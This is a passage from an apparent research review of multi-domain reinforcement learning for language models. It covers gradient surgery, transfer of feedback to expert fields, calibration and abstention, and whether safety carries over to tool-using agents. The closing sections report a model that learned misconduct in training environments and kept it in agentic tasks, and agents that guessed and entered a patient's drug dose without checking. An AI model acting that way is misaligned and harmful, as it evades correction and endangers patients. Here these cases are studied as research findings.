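Cai and colleagues' remedy keeps the mixture and edits the updates. Gradient surgery, an older method that they adapted, acts when the updates that mathematics and chat call for, $g_m$ and $g_c$, interfere with each other, so that $g_m \cdot g_c$ is negative. It then removes from each update the part that opposes the other:

$$g_m' = g_m - \frac{g_m\cdot g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c$$

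and does the same for chat. Take a model with two parameters, where mathematics calls for the update (1, 0) and chat for (−1, 1). Simply adding them gives (0, 1), which does nothing for mathematics. After surgery the mathematics update is (0.5, 0.5) and the chat update is (0, 1), and they add up to (0.5, 1.5). Mathematics now makes half the progress it would have made alone, and chat makes as much as it did under the plain sum.

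Applying this surgery to the whole model at once can hold back parts that have no conflict, so Cai and colleagues applied it separately to each component of the network. On Qwen, the resulting model scored 60.0 in mathematics, close to the mathematics specialist, and 50.6 in chat, better than the chat specialist. The extra calculation took under three minutes in a 30-hour run. When they added instructions as a third domain, surgery barely changed Qwen's average over all tests (45.0 with it, 44.6 without) but still raised Llama's substantially, from 27.3 to 32.6.

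If this result holds up, it favours a shared procedure. The team still needs a reward for each domain, but it can use one run, one set of optimiser settings and a general rule for handling the conflicts.

### Do checks and preferences conflict?

Together, the two studies suggest that checked rewards are compatible with one another and that problems start when a preference reward is added. But the studies differ in other ways, including their starting models. *To Mix or To Merge* started from a model that had already learned from 14 million examples, 4.3 million of them chat. Cai and colleagues started from models without this preparation, so reinforcement learning had to teach basic conversational behaviour as well as improve it. Mathematics updates may do less harm to a model that can already hold a conversation.

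Rewards from verifiers can conflict too. In *Harmony in Diversity*, Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained on mathematics, code, science, tool use and safety, with a verifier for every domain, and still describe trade-offs between them. Their method limits harmful interactions between domains and uses helpful ones. It beat single-domain training by 1.05 points on average and earlier methods for reducing interference by 3.17, so those earlier methods scored about two points below single-domain training.

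Yu and colleagues also offer a reason why interference can look smaller than it is. They split the effect of other prompts on a given prompt into a helpful part and a harmful part, and found that the two nearly cancelled. If the helpful part is 0.40 and the harmful part is 0.38, the net effect is 0.02, the same as if the parts were 0.03 and 0.01, but the policy gains and loses much more. That would fit the AIME results, where large gains on some problems accompanied large losses on others.

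*Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report from Nvidia (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), points to conflicts of both kinds. It found that training the model to follow precise instructions, with exact checks on its answers, can lower scores for human preference, while later training on preferences had a negligible effect on instruction following. Some training with verifiable rewards also shortened the model's reasoning and could make it worse at mathematics, even though mathematics has verifiable answers too.

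The type of reward is therefore probably one cause among several. Length and style may matter as much. A policy that learns to obey a strict word limit, or to stop reasoning early, will do the same in domains where this does harm, whatever kind of reward taught it. Settling the question would require an experiment that changes only the chat reward, for example from a fitted reward model to a rubric, and keeps the same starting model and mathematics and chat prompts.

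Meta's experiment shows that a check and a preference can also work well together within one task. The reward model scored how good the code looked, the unit tests rejected code that didn't run correctly, and the combination did far better than the reward model alone.

### What developers do, and their reasons

Large developers differ in how they train one model on many domains. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, they trained DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on several domains at once, but for GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash they trained separate specialists and then combined them. The paper adds that these developers published few detailed comparisons of the alternatives.

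Nvidia's team used all three approaches in one model, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. After fine-tuning the model, the team trained it for about 180 steps to follow precise instructions, then for 70 steps on a mixture of science questions, tool use and structured output. They then ran a round of on-policy distillation, followed by separate stages for human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering.

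Yang and colleagues give three reasons for training mostly on one domain at a time. They say that later stages rarely damage what the model learned earlier, that each stage can have its own settings, and that single-domain batches waste less time because their answers take about equally long to write and check. They mixed three domains where they saw no loss on their tests and where answer lengths and checking times were similar.

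The first reason conflicts with Cai and colleagues' results, in which a second stage often undid much of the first. It is also hard to reconcile with the rest of Nvidia's report. The team saw scores fluctuate during training and added the distillation stage to recover what the model had lost. The teacher for mathematics was the model from before any reinforcement learning. Careful ordering seems to have reduced forgetting but not prevented it.

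*To Mix or To Merge* found that mixed training took less compute overall, while Nvidia's team found single-domain batches more efficient. Both can be true, because each mixed step in *To Mix or To Merge* took more compute than the average specialist step. Better engineering may narrow that difference. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a training system with a scheduler designed to handle tasks of very different lengths, so that short ones don't have to wait for long ones.

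The order of the stages varies too. Nvidia trained its model to follow precise instructions before training it on human preferences, so that the second stage could repair the damage done by the first. It had used a different order for its previous model, and says the best order depends on how a particular model behaves. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the Chinese retailer JD.com trained on preferences first, using direct preference optimisation, and then ran reinforcement learning across a range of environments.

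Distillation has the strongest published support of Nvidia's choices. On AIME 2025, it raised the score from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 steps, while GRPO reached 91.0% after 25. On a test of difficult chat prompts, 52 steps of distillation raised the score from 71.5% to 85.5%, while 160 steps of training on human preferences raised it to 80.7%. In creative writing, both methods ended at about 71%. Distillation is a fast way to combine abilities once the teachers have been trained, but these step counts exclude that training, and one teacher had itself gone through preference training.

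There is much less published support for separate optimiser settings. Xu and colleagues and Nvidia's team both argue for them, and DeepSeek found that domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, but the two studies that compared schedules most directly kept most settings the same. A team could test whether its domains need separate settings by training a mixture twice, once with shared settings and once with a different KL limit for chat, changing nothing else.

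*To Mix or To Merge* recommends mixed training when computing time is limited, and combining specialists when they already exist or when the model has to check its own reasoning. A team that adds conversation to the mixture should also train a small chat specialist for comparison. If the mixed model does worse at chat than the specialist, the team can try more chat prompts, gradient surgery or a final round of distillation before training chat separately. It should base this decision on more than one chat test, since a single test accounted for nearly all of the gap on Qwen.

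## Does training on general content improve answers on expert content?

Mixing domains and merging specialists both require a reward for every domain. No team has one for every expert field, because expert judgements are expensive and users may ask about any field, including veterinary surgery and maritime law. If feedback on everyday requests also improved answers in expert fields, a team could collect general judgements and would not need expert ones for most fields. Researchers use the term "transfer" for improvement in a domain that supplied no training feedback.

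### How to measure transfer

Measuring transfer takes three scores in the new domain: one from the model before training ($s_0$), one after training on another domain ($s_{\text{other}}$), and one after training on the new domain itself ($s_{\text{own}}$). If $s_{\text{other}}$ is higher than $s_0$, something carried over. The third score shows what in-domain data would have achieved, so the share of that benefit that the team gets without any in-domain data is

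$$\frac{s_{\text{other}} - s_0}{s_{\text{own}} - s_0}$$

Researchers often report a simpler figure, the generalisation gap, which is the score in the training domain minus the score in the new one. Used alone, it can mislead. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and had a small judge model, GPT-5-nano, compare its summaries with human-written ones. These are the percentages of comparisons the model won:

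| Training | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit summaries | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 |
| Fine-tuning on news summaries | 66.2 | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Reddit preferences, with direct preference optimisation (DPO) | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 |
| Reddit preferences, with PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 |
| Reddit preferences, with GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 |

Fine-tuning on Reddit more than doubled the model's news score, raising it by 20.1 points. Fine-tuning on news raised it by 38.9 points, so Reddit data provided 52% of the benefit of news data. The gap of 23.5 points after fine-tuning on Reddit does not show a failure to transfer, because the untrained model already had a gap of 29 points.

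The last three rows show the problem even more clearly. Their gaps range from −15.4 to 31.8, yet the three models did almost equally well on news. DPO has a large gap because it improved Reddit summaries so much, and PPO has a negative one partly because it made them worse than fine-tuning had. Karouzos and colleagues treat the large gap as evidence that DPO specialises too narrowly. They have some other support for this, since a second DPO run on Reddit data won only 38.3% of news comparisons. (The paper's tables disagree about which of the two runs came after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.)

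Small gaps may also be noise. Karouzos and colleagues used 500 prompts per domain to measure diversity. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of about 3.2 points. A gap of less than about 6 points, such as GRPO's 3.8, therefore can't be distinguished from zero.

This Llama model had been trained only to predict text, so much of its improvement on news may have come from learning what a summary is. A model that can already summarise would probably improve less.

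### Three pairs of everyday domains

In the same study as the summaries, Karouzos and colleagues also trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a cooking forum, and trained models to handle requests about cybercrime safely and tested them on requests about violence. They used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and five ways of learning from preferences: DPO, PPO, GRPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked as desirable or undesirable, and ORPO combines imitating the preferred answer with learning to avoid the rejected one.

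Fine-tuning on engineers' answers did not improve Llama's answers to cooking questions. Llama won 61.4% of the comparisons on these questions before fine-tuning, 60.1% after fine-tuning on engineers' answers, and 64.9% after fine-tuning on cooks' answers. The researchers suggest that helpfulness transfers easily because the gaps on the forums were small, but the gaps were small because the model already did about equally well on both forums before fine-tuning.

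One user on the cooking forum asked why recipes put vegetables under a roasting turkey. A model trained on engineers' answers explained that the vegetables soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires, while one also trained on cooking data discussed stock and gravy. When the researchers told the judge to expect a professional cook's manner and no engineering jargon, the engineering-trained DPO model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%. The drop reflected tone as much as usefulness, because the user had specifically asked about smoke.

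On the safety task, transfer depended on the training algorithm. Fine-tuning on cybercrime left the share of safe responses to requests about violence at 39–42%. But KTO training on cybercrime preferences raised OLMo's share from 48.2% to 76.5%, while DPO raised it to 58.1%.

Giving the models data from the new domain had the largest effect. That domain had no human preference data, so the researchers had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, answer the target prompts and treated each of its answers as preferred to the original human one. Fine-tuning on the larger model's news summaries raised the smaller Llama's win rate on news to 83.4%. Using only a tenth of them worked equally well, at 83.7%. Fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts instead raised the news win rate to only 44.2%. Most of the benefit therefore came from examples in the right domain rather than from the quality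 of the larger model's writing.

The 83.4% overstates the improvement, however. In a check of 200 news pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's summary over the human one 96.5% of the time, so a model that copied the larger one would score well with this judge almost automatically. The synthetic data also made the output more uniform. The researchers sampled 16 summaries of each article and measured how much they differed in meaning, with 0 meaning no difference. The result was 0.46 after fine-tuning on Reddit, but 0.07 after DPO on synthetic news preferences and 0.25 after GRPO on them. Similar summaries of one article may just be consistent. A clearer warning is that about 10% of the summaries opened with the larger model's template, "The article discusses", whatever the topic, compared with about 0.2% of human summaries.

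None of this tests transfer to expert content, because ordinary readers could judge the answers. The volunteers who checked GPT-5-nano's verdicts on the forums needed no knowledge of engineering or cooking. Ordinary readers could also judge the summaries in the 2020 experiment that applied a Reddit-trained summariser to news.

### From everyday chat to medical conversations

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant test in *Rubrics on Trial*. They trained three small models on about 2,000 real conversations with chatbots and tested them on medicine. Their main aim was to write better rubrics without human help. Their system has a language model propose one criterion at a time, then tests whether meeting it makes an answer better.

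To test a criterion, the system first writes an answer that meets it, then edits that answer to violate it. This comparison alone would let through pointless criteria, since the edit may remove something useful. For example, if the criterion for a question about prime numbers requires two steps of reasoning, the edit might leave only the final answer. So the system also writes the best answer it can that violates the criterion, such as a correct one-step explanation, and edits it to meet the criterion. It keeps the criterion only if a judge model prefers the version that meets it in both comparisons. The system rejects the two-step criterion because splitting a good explanation in two doesn't improve it.

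The researchers used these rubrics as rewards in GRPO. They then tested the models on HealthBench-Hard, 1,000 difficult conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria. Averaged over the three models, the scores out of 100 were:

| Quality | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25.3 | 26.0 | +0.7 |
| Completeness | 15.9 | 20.0 | +4.1 |
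| Quality of communication | 50.6 | 54.3 | +3.8 |
| Awareness of context | 16.4 | 17.7 | +1.3 |
| Following instructions | 41.7 | 43.8 | +2.2 |
| Average of the five | 30.0 | 32.4 | +2.4 |

Training on everyday conversations improved answers in medical ones, and better general rubrics improved them more. With rubrics a model wrote in a single attempt, the average score rose by only 0.8 points. A team can therefore improve its results in an expert field somewhat by improving its general reward.

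But the improvement was small, and most of it came from covering more of what the physicians wanted and explaining it better. The models were hardly more accurate. Some of the gain in coverage may come from longer answers, since the medical test did not control for length. On a general chat test, the seven-billion-parameter model's win rate rose by 19 points, but by only 9 after an adjustment for length.

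Yang and colleagues did not train a model on medical conversations for comparison, so $s_{\text{own}}$ is missing. The 2.4 points could be most of what medical training would have achieved or a small fraction of it. Real chats include some questions about health, so the training data may have contained some medical content.

### From one expert field to another

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and found that expert data from one field can help in others. A language model read published papers and extracted a research goal from each, along with ten criteria for a good plan. The policy, Qwen3-30B, wrote a plan from the goal alone, and a frozen copy of the same model graded the plan against the criteria.

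A plan earned credit for a criterion only if the relevant part also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and no more costly than necessary. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus a penalty for plans longer than 750 words. The researchers trained separate models on machine learning papers, medical papers, and arXiv preprints in eight subjects, including physics and economics. Three leading models then graded the plans.

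The medical model scored 15% higher than the untrained model on machine learning goals and 17.5% higher on arXiv goals. These are relative gains, so a score of 30 would rise to 34.5 and 35.3 respectively. On arXiv goals, it also beat the model trained on arXiv papers. Goel and colleagues suspect that the arXiv papers made poorer training material because many had not been peer reviewed, in which case the quality of a dataset can matter more than whether it comes from the right field.

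An experiment that trained a smaller model on machine learning goals may explain why so much carried over. Before training, the model's plans satisfied 12.0% of the criteria. Training with both the specific criteria and the general guidelines raised this to 29.7%, and training with the guidelines alone raised it to 20.9%. The guidelines alone therefore produced about half the improvement, and all seven of them would be the same in any field.

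The evidence that the plans became better is strongest in machine learning, where 25 experts compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of judgements. No experts judged the medical or arXiv plans. The three leading models gave conflicting results when they compared whole medical plans instead of marking them against criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the trained model's plan 69.1% of the time, GPT-5 60.7% and Claude Sonnet 4 28.5%.

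Training also made the models' plans more complicated. The machine learning experts judged the trained model's plans sounder 72.5% of the time but more feasible only 36.4% of the time. In the leading models' grading, the trained models scored lower on cost and effort in all three fields. An unnecessary experiment in machine learning wastes computing time, but an unnecessary step in a clinical study may waste patients' time or put them at risk.

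Graders can transfer between fields too. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a cheap way to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. They gave Qwen3-1.7B the question, the answer and the criterion, but did not ask it for a verdict. They left the model itself unchanged and trained a simple classifier to predict the verdict from its internal representation of the text. The classifiers learned from labels by GPT-4o, in either science or medicine:

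| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on single criteria (macro-F1) | Correlation of total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Science | 0.754 | 0.720 |
| Medicine | Medicine | 0.782 | 0.620 |
| Science | Medicine | 0.718 | 0.789 |
| Medicine | Science | 0.702 | 0.580 |

Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria, so a grader that marked everything as met would score no more than 0.5. On medical criteria, the grader trained on science had a macro-F1 0.064 lower than the one trained on medicine. But its total scores for each answer were closer to GPT-4o's, with an average error of 0.091 against 0.140 and a higher correlation. Since reinforcement learning uses the total, the science-trained grader might provide the better reward even for medicine. However, the correlation covers answers to different questions, while GRPO needs a reward that can rank answers to the same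 question.

The rubric already contains much of the medical knowledge, which makes this good transfer less surprising. The labels also came from GPT-4o, so the test measures agreement with another model rather than with physicians.

Changing which model wrote the answers lowered the grader's performance at least as much as changing the field did. In a separate test on science, Xie and colleagues found that the grader's macro-F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when the answers came from two unfamiliar models. So a team that adds a new field and a new policy at the same time can't tell which caused a drop in accuracy.

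### From easy problems to hard ones

Researchers have also tested whether judgements on easy problems can train a model for hard ones. If they can, people could supervise models on work that they can't judge themselves. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained reward models on the easier levels of a collection of competition mathematics problems, then used them to score solutions to the harder levels. The reward models helped both in choosing the best of many solutions and in training the policy further. Sun and colleagues argued that the ability to judge solutions carries over to harder problems better than the ability to produce them. In the same year, Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions.

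Later work has been less encouraging. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Yeganeh Kordi and colleagues ranked questions by how often thousands of language models answered them correctly, rather than by human judgments of difficulty. They found that neither easy nor hard training data consistently improved results across the full range of difficulty.

Even the encouraging results on transfer from easy to hard problems apply only partly to expert content, because they are evidence about long reasoning and provide little evidence about missing knowledge. A hard algebra problem uses the same rules as an easy one, in a longer chain, so a judge that can spot a false step in one may spot it in the other. A question about an unusual drug interaction may need only one step of reasoning, but that step depends on a fact that no easy question contains.

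### Judgements that only insiders can make

Some expert judgements depend on what a particular organisation wants. In June 2026, researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater described a model that they had trained to sort financial documents. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* is one of two nearly identical versions of their report. Three of the six tasks were to decide whether a document was relevant, for example whether an article would matter to a senior investor. The others were to find standard text in emails and research documents. Accuracy means agreement with Bridgewater's own investors:

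| Model | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Leading general models, told only what the task was | about 50 |
| Best leading model, with the best instructions | 78.2 |
| Qwen3-235B before training | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-235B after standard GRPO | 73.5 |
| Qwen3-235B after the full training method | 84.7 |

The trained model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than the best general model, and each task cost less than a thirteenth as much to run. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* (2026) points out that the correct answers depended on Bridgewater's private ways of working. The leading models did not fail for lack of financial knowledge. For example, a small company's initial public offering is financial news, but it doesn't interest an investor who follows whole economies. Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* credits the improvement to labels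 from the fund's investors rather than to public financial text.

Both companies have an interest in this conclusion. Thinking Machines Lab sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used for the training, and the report recommends custom models. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* (2026) notes that the figures come from the companies' internal evaluation.

The result is also weaker evidence for the value of expert labels than it seems. With standard GRPO, the model trained on the same task still scored below the best general model. It scored higher only after three changes to the training method, and removing any one of them lowered its accuracy to between 72% and 75%. One change was to fill each batch with a single task instead of mixing all six. This is unusually strong evidence for tuning the training procedure as well as the data, though it comes from one set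 of related tasks.

The report doesn't isolate the effect of the expert labels, because it gives no accuracy figure for a model trained on the uncorrected non-expert labels. Bridgewater first bought labels from non-experts, and models trained on them did poorly. To find the errors, the team trained a model on these labels and tested it on the same examples. Investors then reviewed only the examples where the model disagreed with its training labels. This saves expert time, but it misses any mistake the non-experts made consistently, because the model learns to make it too.

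Defenders of general training can also cite the second row of the table, where better instructions raised the leading models' accuracy from about 50% to as much as 78.2% without further training. Part of this gain came from asking the models to sort articles into three groups (relevant and interesting, relevant but uninteresting, and irrelevant). So a general model can follow many professional priorities once someone has written them down. Training on expert labels helped with what the investors could recognise but had trouble explaining.

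### Which parts of a good answer carry over

Suppose someone has missed a dose of a heart drug and asks a chatbot whether to take two today. A model trained on everyday requests may have learned to ask which drug it is, cover the obvious possibilities and explain them clearly. These habits are useful in almost any field, which fits the pattern on HealthBench-Hard. The same training may also teach the model to check its answer against the question. That would fit the results for the research plans, which improved when the reward included general guidelines on overlooked flaws and consistency.

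General feedback is much less likely to teach a model the rule for a specific drug than to teach it good general habits. If the model already learned the rule from the text it was trained on before any feedback, those habits can help it apply the rule. If it didn't, a more thorough answer creates more opportunities for error.

A model can produce every relevant fact and still put them in the wrong order. A pharmacist might begin with the symptoms that require an ambulance and leave the explanation for later, while training on everyday content may lead the model to write a friendly introduction and a balanced list. Correcting this requires either an instruction that states the pharmacist's order or examples that show it.

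The first fix to try in a new field probably depends on how the answers fail. If they are badly organised or incomplete, a better general reward may be enough. If the facts are right but the emphasis is wrong, experts can write instructions before anyone pays for labels. If the facts are wrong, correcting them takes reference answers, access to sources or a model with more knowledge.

A team can test whether general training improves expert answers by using a few hundred questions from the field. The team would compare answers from the model before general training, the model after it, and a copy given a little extra training on the field. Experts should mark accuracy, completeness and emphasis separately, on answers of similar length. An overall score could rise because the answers are more complete, even if the advice about a missed dose of medication, for example, is still wrong.

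## Do instruction-following, honesty and caution carry over to unfamiliar work?

A model that lacks the facts for a good expert answer can still behave well. Suppose a vet asks a chatbot for the dose of an unusual sedative for a ferret, and wants the answer in one line. The model can keep to one line, admit that it isn't sure of the dose, and decline to help if a later message reveals a plan to drug a flatmate. It doesn't need to know the dose to do any of these things, so instruction-following, honesty and caution might carry over to new fields even where knowledge does not. This matters for safety because a model that is careful only in familiar fields is most dangerous in those where nobody has checked it.

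### What InstructGPT showed

The early evidence for broad transfer is that InstructGPT could handle computer code and languages other than English, even though its training data included little code and was more than 96% English. Ouyang and colleagues considered this important because having people supervise a model on every task would be prohibitively expensive.

The InstructGPT researchers did not measure this transfer but demonstrated it with prompts they chose to illustrate the behaviour. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more story prompts, while InstructGPT wrote the story. When a prompt asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers also reported that GPT-3 answered the code question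 about half the time, and that InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.

The InstructGPT paper did measure transfer to work closer to the training data. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on prompts from customers who had supplied no training data, and contractors who had labelled none of the training data preferred it about as often as those who had labelled some. Honesty improved too. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a public set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most versions of InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3.

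Caution did not improve in the same way. The contractors had put helpfulness first during training, and the model followed harmful instructions in most cases. Better instruction-following made it safer or more dangerous depending on the instructions. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked for respectful text, far more when asked for toxic text, and about as many when asked for neither.

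Caution can also carry over to questions that don't need it. Labellers were instructed to reward humility, and the researchers suspect that this taught the model to hedge. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could predict the outcome accurately. Yet when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Few training prompts had contained false premises, so the model had little practice in rejecting them.

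### Admitting ignorance in medicine and law

Later researchers measured honesty on tasks less like the training tasks, mostly by asking models to state how confident they were. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so a model that states 90% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a gap of 0.30. Discrimination is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and assigning confidence at random would give 0.5.

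Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, had GPT-4.1-mini answer each training question several times. They worked out how often answers with a given level of agreement were right, and trained the model to state that figure as its confidence. This was supervised fine-tuning, on academic, mathematical and trivia questions. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) used reinforcement learning instead, and trained Llama-3-8B on trivia alone. If the model states confidence $p$, its reward (before rescaling) is

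$$R = \begin{cases}\log p & \text{if the answer is right}\\ \log(1-p) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

An answer given with 90% confidence scores −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. A model with an even chance of being right would average −1.20 if it stated 90% confidence, but −0.69 if it stated 50%.

| Study | Tested on | Calibration error, before → after | Discrimination, before → after |
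|---|---|---|---|
| Steyvers and colleagues | Trivia (in training) | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
| | Medicine | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| | Law | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |
| | Common misconceptions | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| *Rewarding Doubt* | Trivia (in training) | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 |
| | Medicine | 0.45 → 0.11 | 0.51 → 0.66 |
| | Common sense | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.54 → 0.64 |

Discrimination improved on every new subject, but by less than it did on trivia. Calibration improved in medicine and law, did not improve on common sense and got worse on misconceptions. The medical result of Steyvers and colleagues may make the method look slightly better than it is, because some of their academic training questions were about health.

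The large fall in calibration error in the second medical test is less impressive than it looks. Llama was right on about half of the medical questions, so assigning 50% confidence to every answer would have produced almost no calibration error without helping the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. Part of the gain may come from lower confidence overall. The discrimination score of 0.66 shows that the model also learned to separate right answers from wrong ones somewhat, but a wrong answer would still get higher confidence than a right one about a third of the time.

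Steyvers and colleagues found an easy way to improve transfer, which was to also train the model to pick which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both exercises lowered calibration error to 0.15 in medicine and in law, although neither exercise used questions from those benchmarks. Practising one skill in two forms may make a model less likely to learn a trick that works in only one of them.

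Other work provides evidence of some transfer. Damani and colleagues found that their calibration reward also helped on datasets the model had not been trained on. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a small model only on mathematics and improved its calibration on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, few of which the model could answer. The paper concludes that calibration is a skill separate from knowledge.

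### Why confident errors escape

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the confidence that carries over may not be confidence that an answer is true. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models' predictions on topics held out of training had a correlation of 0.73 with their actual accuracy, while the confidence they stated before training had a correlation of 0.04.

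On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. On more distant questions they mostly followed consistency, a measure of how strongly a model favours one option:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is highest when all options are equally likely. Suppose a model gives 97% to one of four drug doses and 1% to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88. If the favoured dose is right, its accuracy on this question is 0.97, and if it is wrong, 0.01. The consistency is 0.88 either way, so a prediction based on it will be high either way.

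Yax and colleagues found that after training on some medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions from other medical topics where it reliably picked the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy well on new arithmetic, but in science and medicine their predictions mostly reflected how consistently they gave the same answer. The researchers suggest that a model has no direct access to the truth, so in a new field the best clue to whether an answer is right is how strongly the model favours it.

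General training can therefore teach a model to flag questions on which its answers vary, but may do little about errors it makes consistently. These could include outdated treatments or legal myths that were common in its training text. The experiment used small models and supervised training, and the models answered without reasoning first. A model that checks its reasoning or looks up a source might catch more of these errors.

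Refusing to answer is harder to transfer than ranking answers by confidence, because the model also needs a cut-off. Suppose answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time on quiz questions but 55% of the time in a new field. A model that answers whenever its confidence reaches 80% will make too many errors there, even if its more confident answers are still more likely to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reports this problem between two sets of general questions. Confidence ranked the answers better, but the benefit of answering was still negative when the calibration came from the other set. The paper's attempts to teach abstention by reinforcement learning were inconclusive. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports useful transfer between general question sets, but the amount depended on which set was used for training and which for testing.

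*Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing, and directly compared the results across fields. Abstention improved in most fields, but biology, medicine and ethics remained difficult.

Evidence on expert fields is still limited. The table above has only two results for medicine and one for law, and both medical tests used multiple-choice questions. A team that adds a field can reset the cut-off with a few hundred questions that have known answers. Resetting it won't help with consistent errors, because no cut-off can separate confident wrong answers from equally confident right ones.

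### From conversation to tasks with tools

Models called agents carry out tasks with tools, such as a web browser or a hospital's records system. Moving from answering questions to this kind of work is a larger shift than moving from trivia to medicine. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of a model that had learned misconduct in production training environments. Ordinary RLHF on chat prompts restored good conduct in chat tests, but the misconduct continued in tasks with tools.

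Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, explain why a model's answers to safety questions might not match its behavior as an agent. A typical question describes a dilemma in a few lines and has the model say which of two or three actions it would take. An agent instead receives a stream of emails, files and chat messages, with the one fact that matters mixed in with irrelevant details such as lunch plans. Nobody tells it that it faces a dilemma, and it has far more actions to choose from. They argue that training has the same weakness as testing, since feedback on described situations may not shape what an agent does in real ones. They accept that the evidence is preliminary.

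*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) offers some evidence from experiments on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without saying by how much. Refusing outright would be unhelpful, and the safe course is to look up the records or ask. Qwen2.5-7B instead guessed a new dose and entered it.

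Plaut tested 19 open models, including four that their developers had already trained for safety, and all of them tended to act at the first opportunity. One judge model rated them between 1.2 and 1.8 on a safety scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI's GPT-5 did better, with a score of 2.6 from the same judge, and was at least as helpful as most of the open models. The scores don't show which part of GPT-5's training made the difference.

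Plaut then trained the four models for safety on half of the ToolEmu tasks, using direct preference optimisation, and tested them on the other half. Safety improved sharply, and on the metformin request Qwen2.5-7B now asked for the dose. A second round of training rewarded helpfulness alone. To see how much safety survived, Plaut calculated

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{help}}}{S_{\text{safe}} - S_{\text{help}}}$$

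where $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety score after safety training only, $S_{\text{help}}$ the score after helpfulness training only, and $S_{\text{both}}$ the score after safety training followed by helpfulness training. If these were 2.6, 1.4 and 2.4, persistence would be 1.0/1.2, or 83%. The actual average was 84%.

When helpfulness training came first, almost none of its gain remained after safety training. Plaut has not ruled out that the helpfulness training may have been weak, which would also explain why it reduced safety so little. Across all the training runs, the safer a model became, the less helpful it was, even though the training data included examples that scored well on both.

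### Is safe conduct harder to generalise?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that safe behaviour is hard to carry over to new tasks partly because of the nature of safety itself. For a drone that ignores safety and flies to whatever point its operator chooses, moving the target by a metre changes the best route by about a metre. If the drone has to avoid a crowd, the same small move can switch the best route to the other side of the crowd, fifty metres away. A drone trained only on the first target will then choose a badly wrong route to the second.

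The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity:

$$\text{Lip}(f) = \sup_{a\neq b} \frac{\lVert f(a)-f(b)\rVert}{\lVert a-b\rVert}$$

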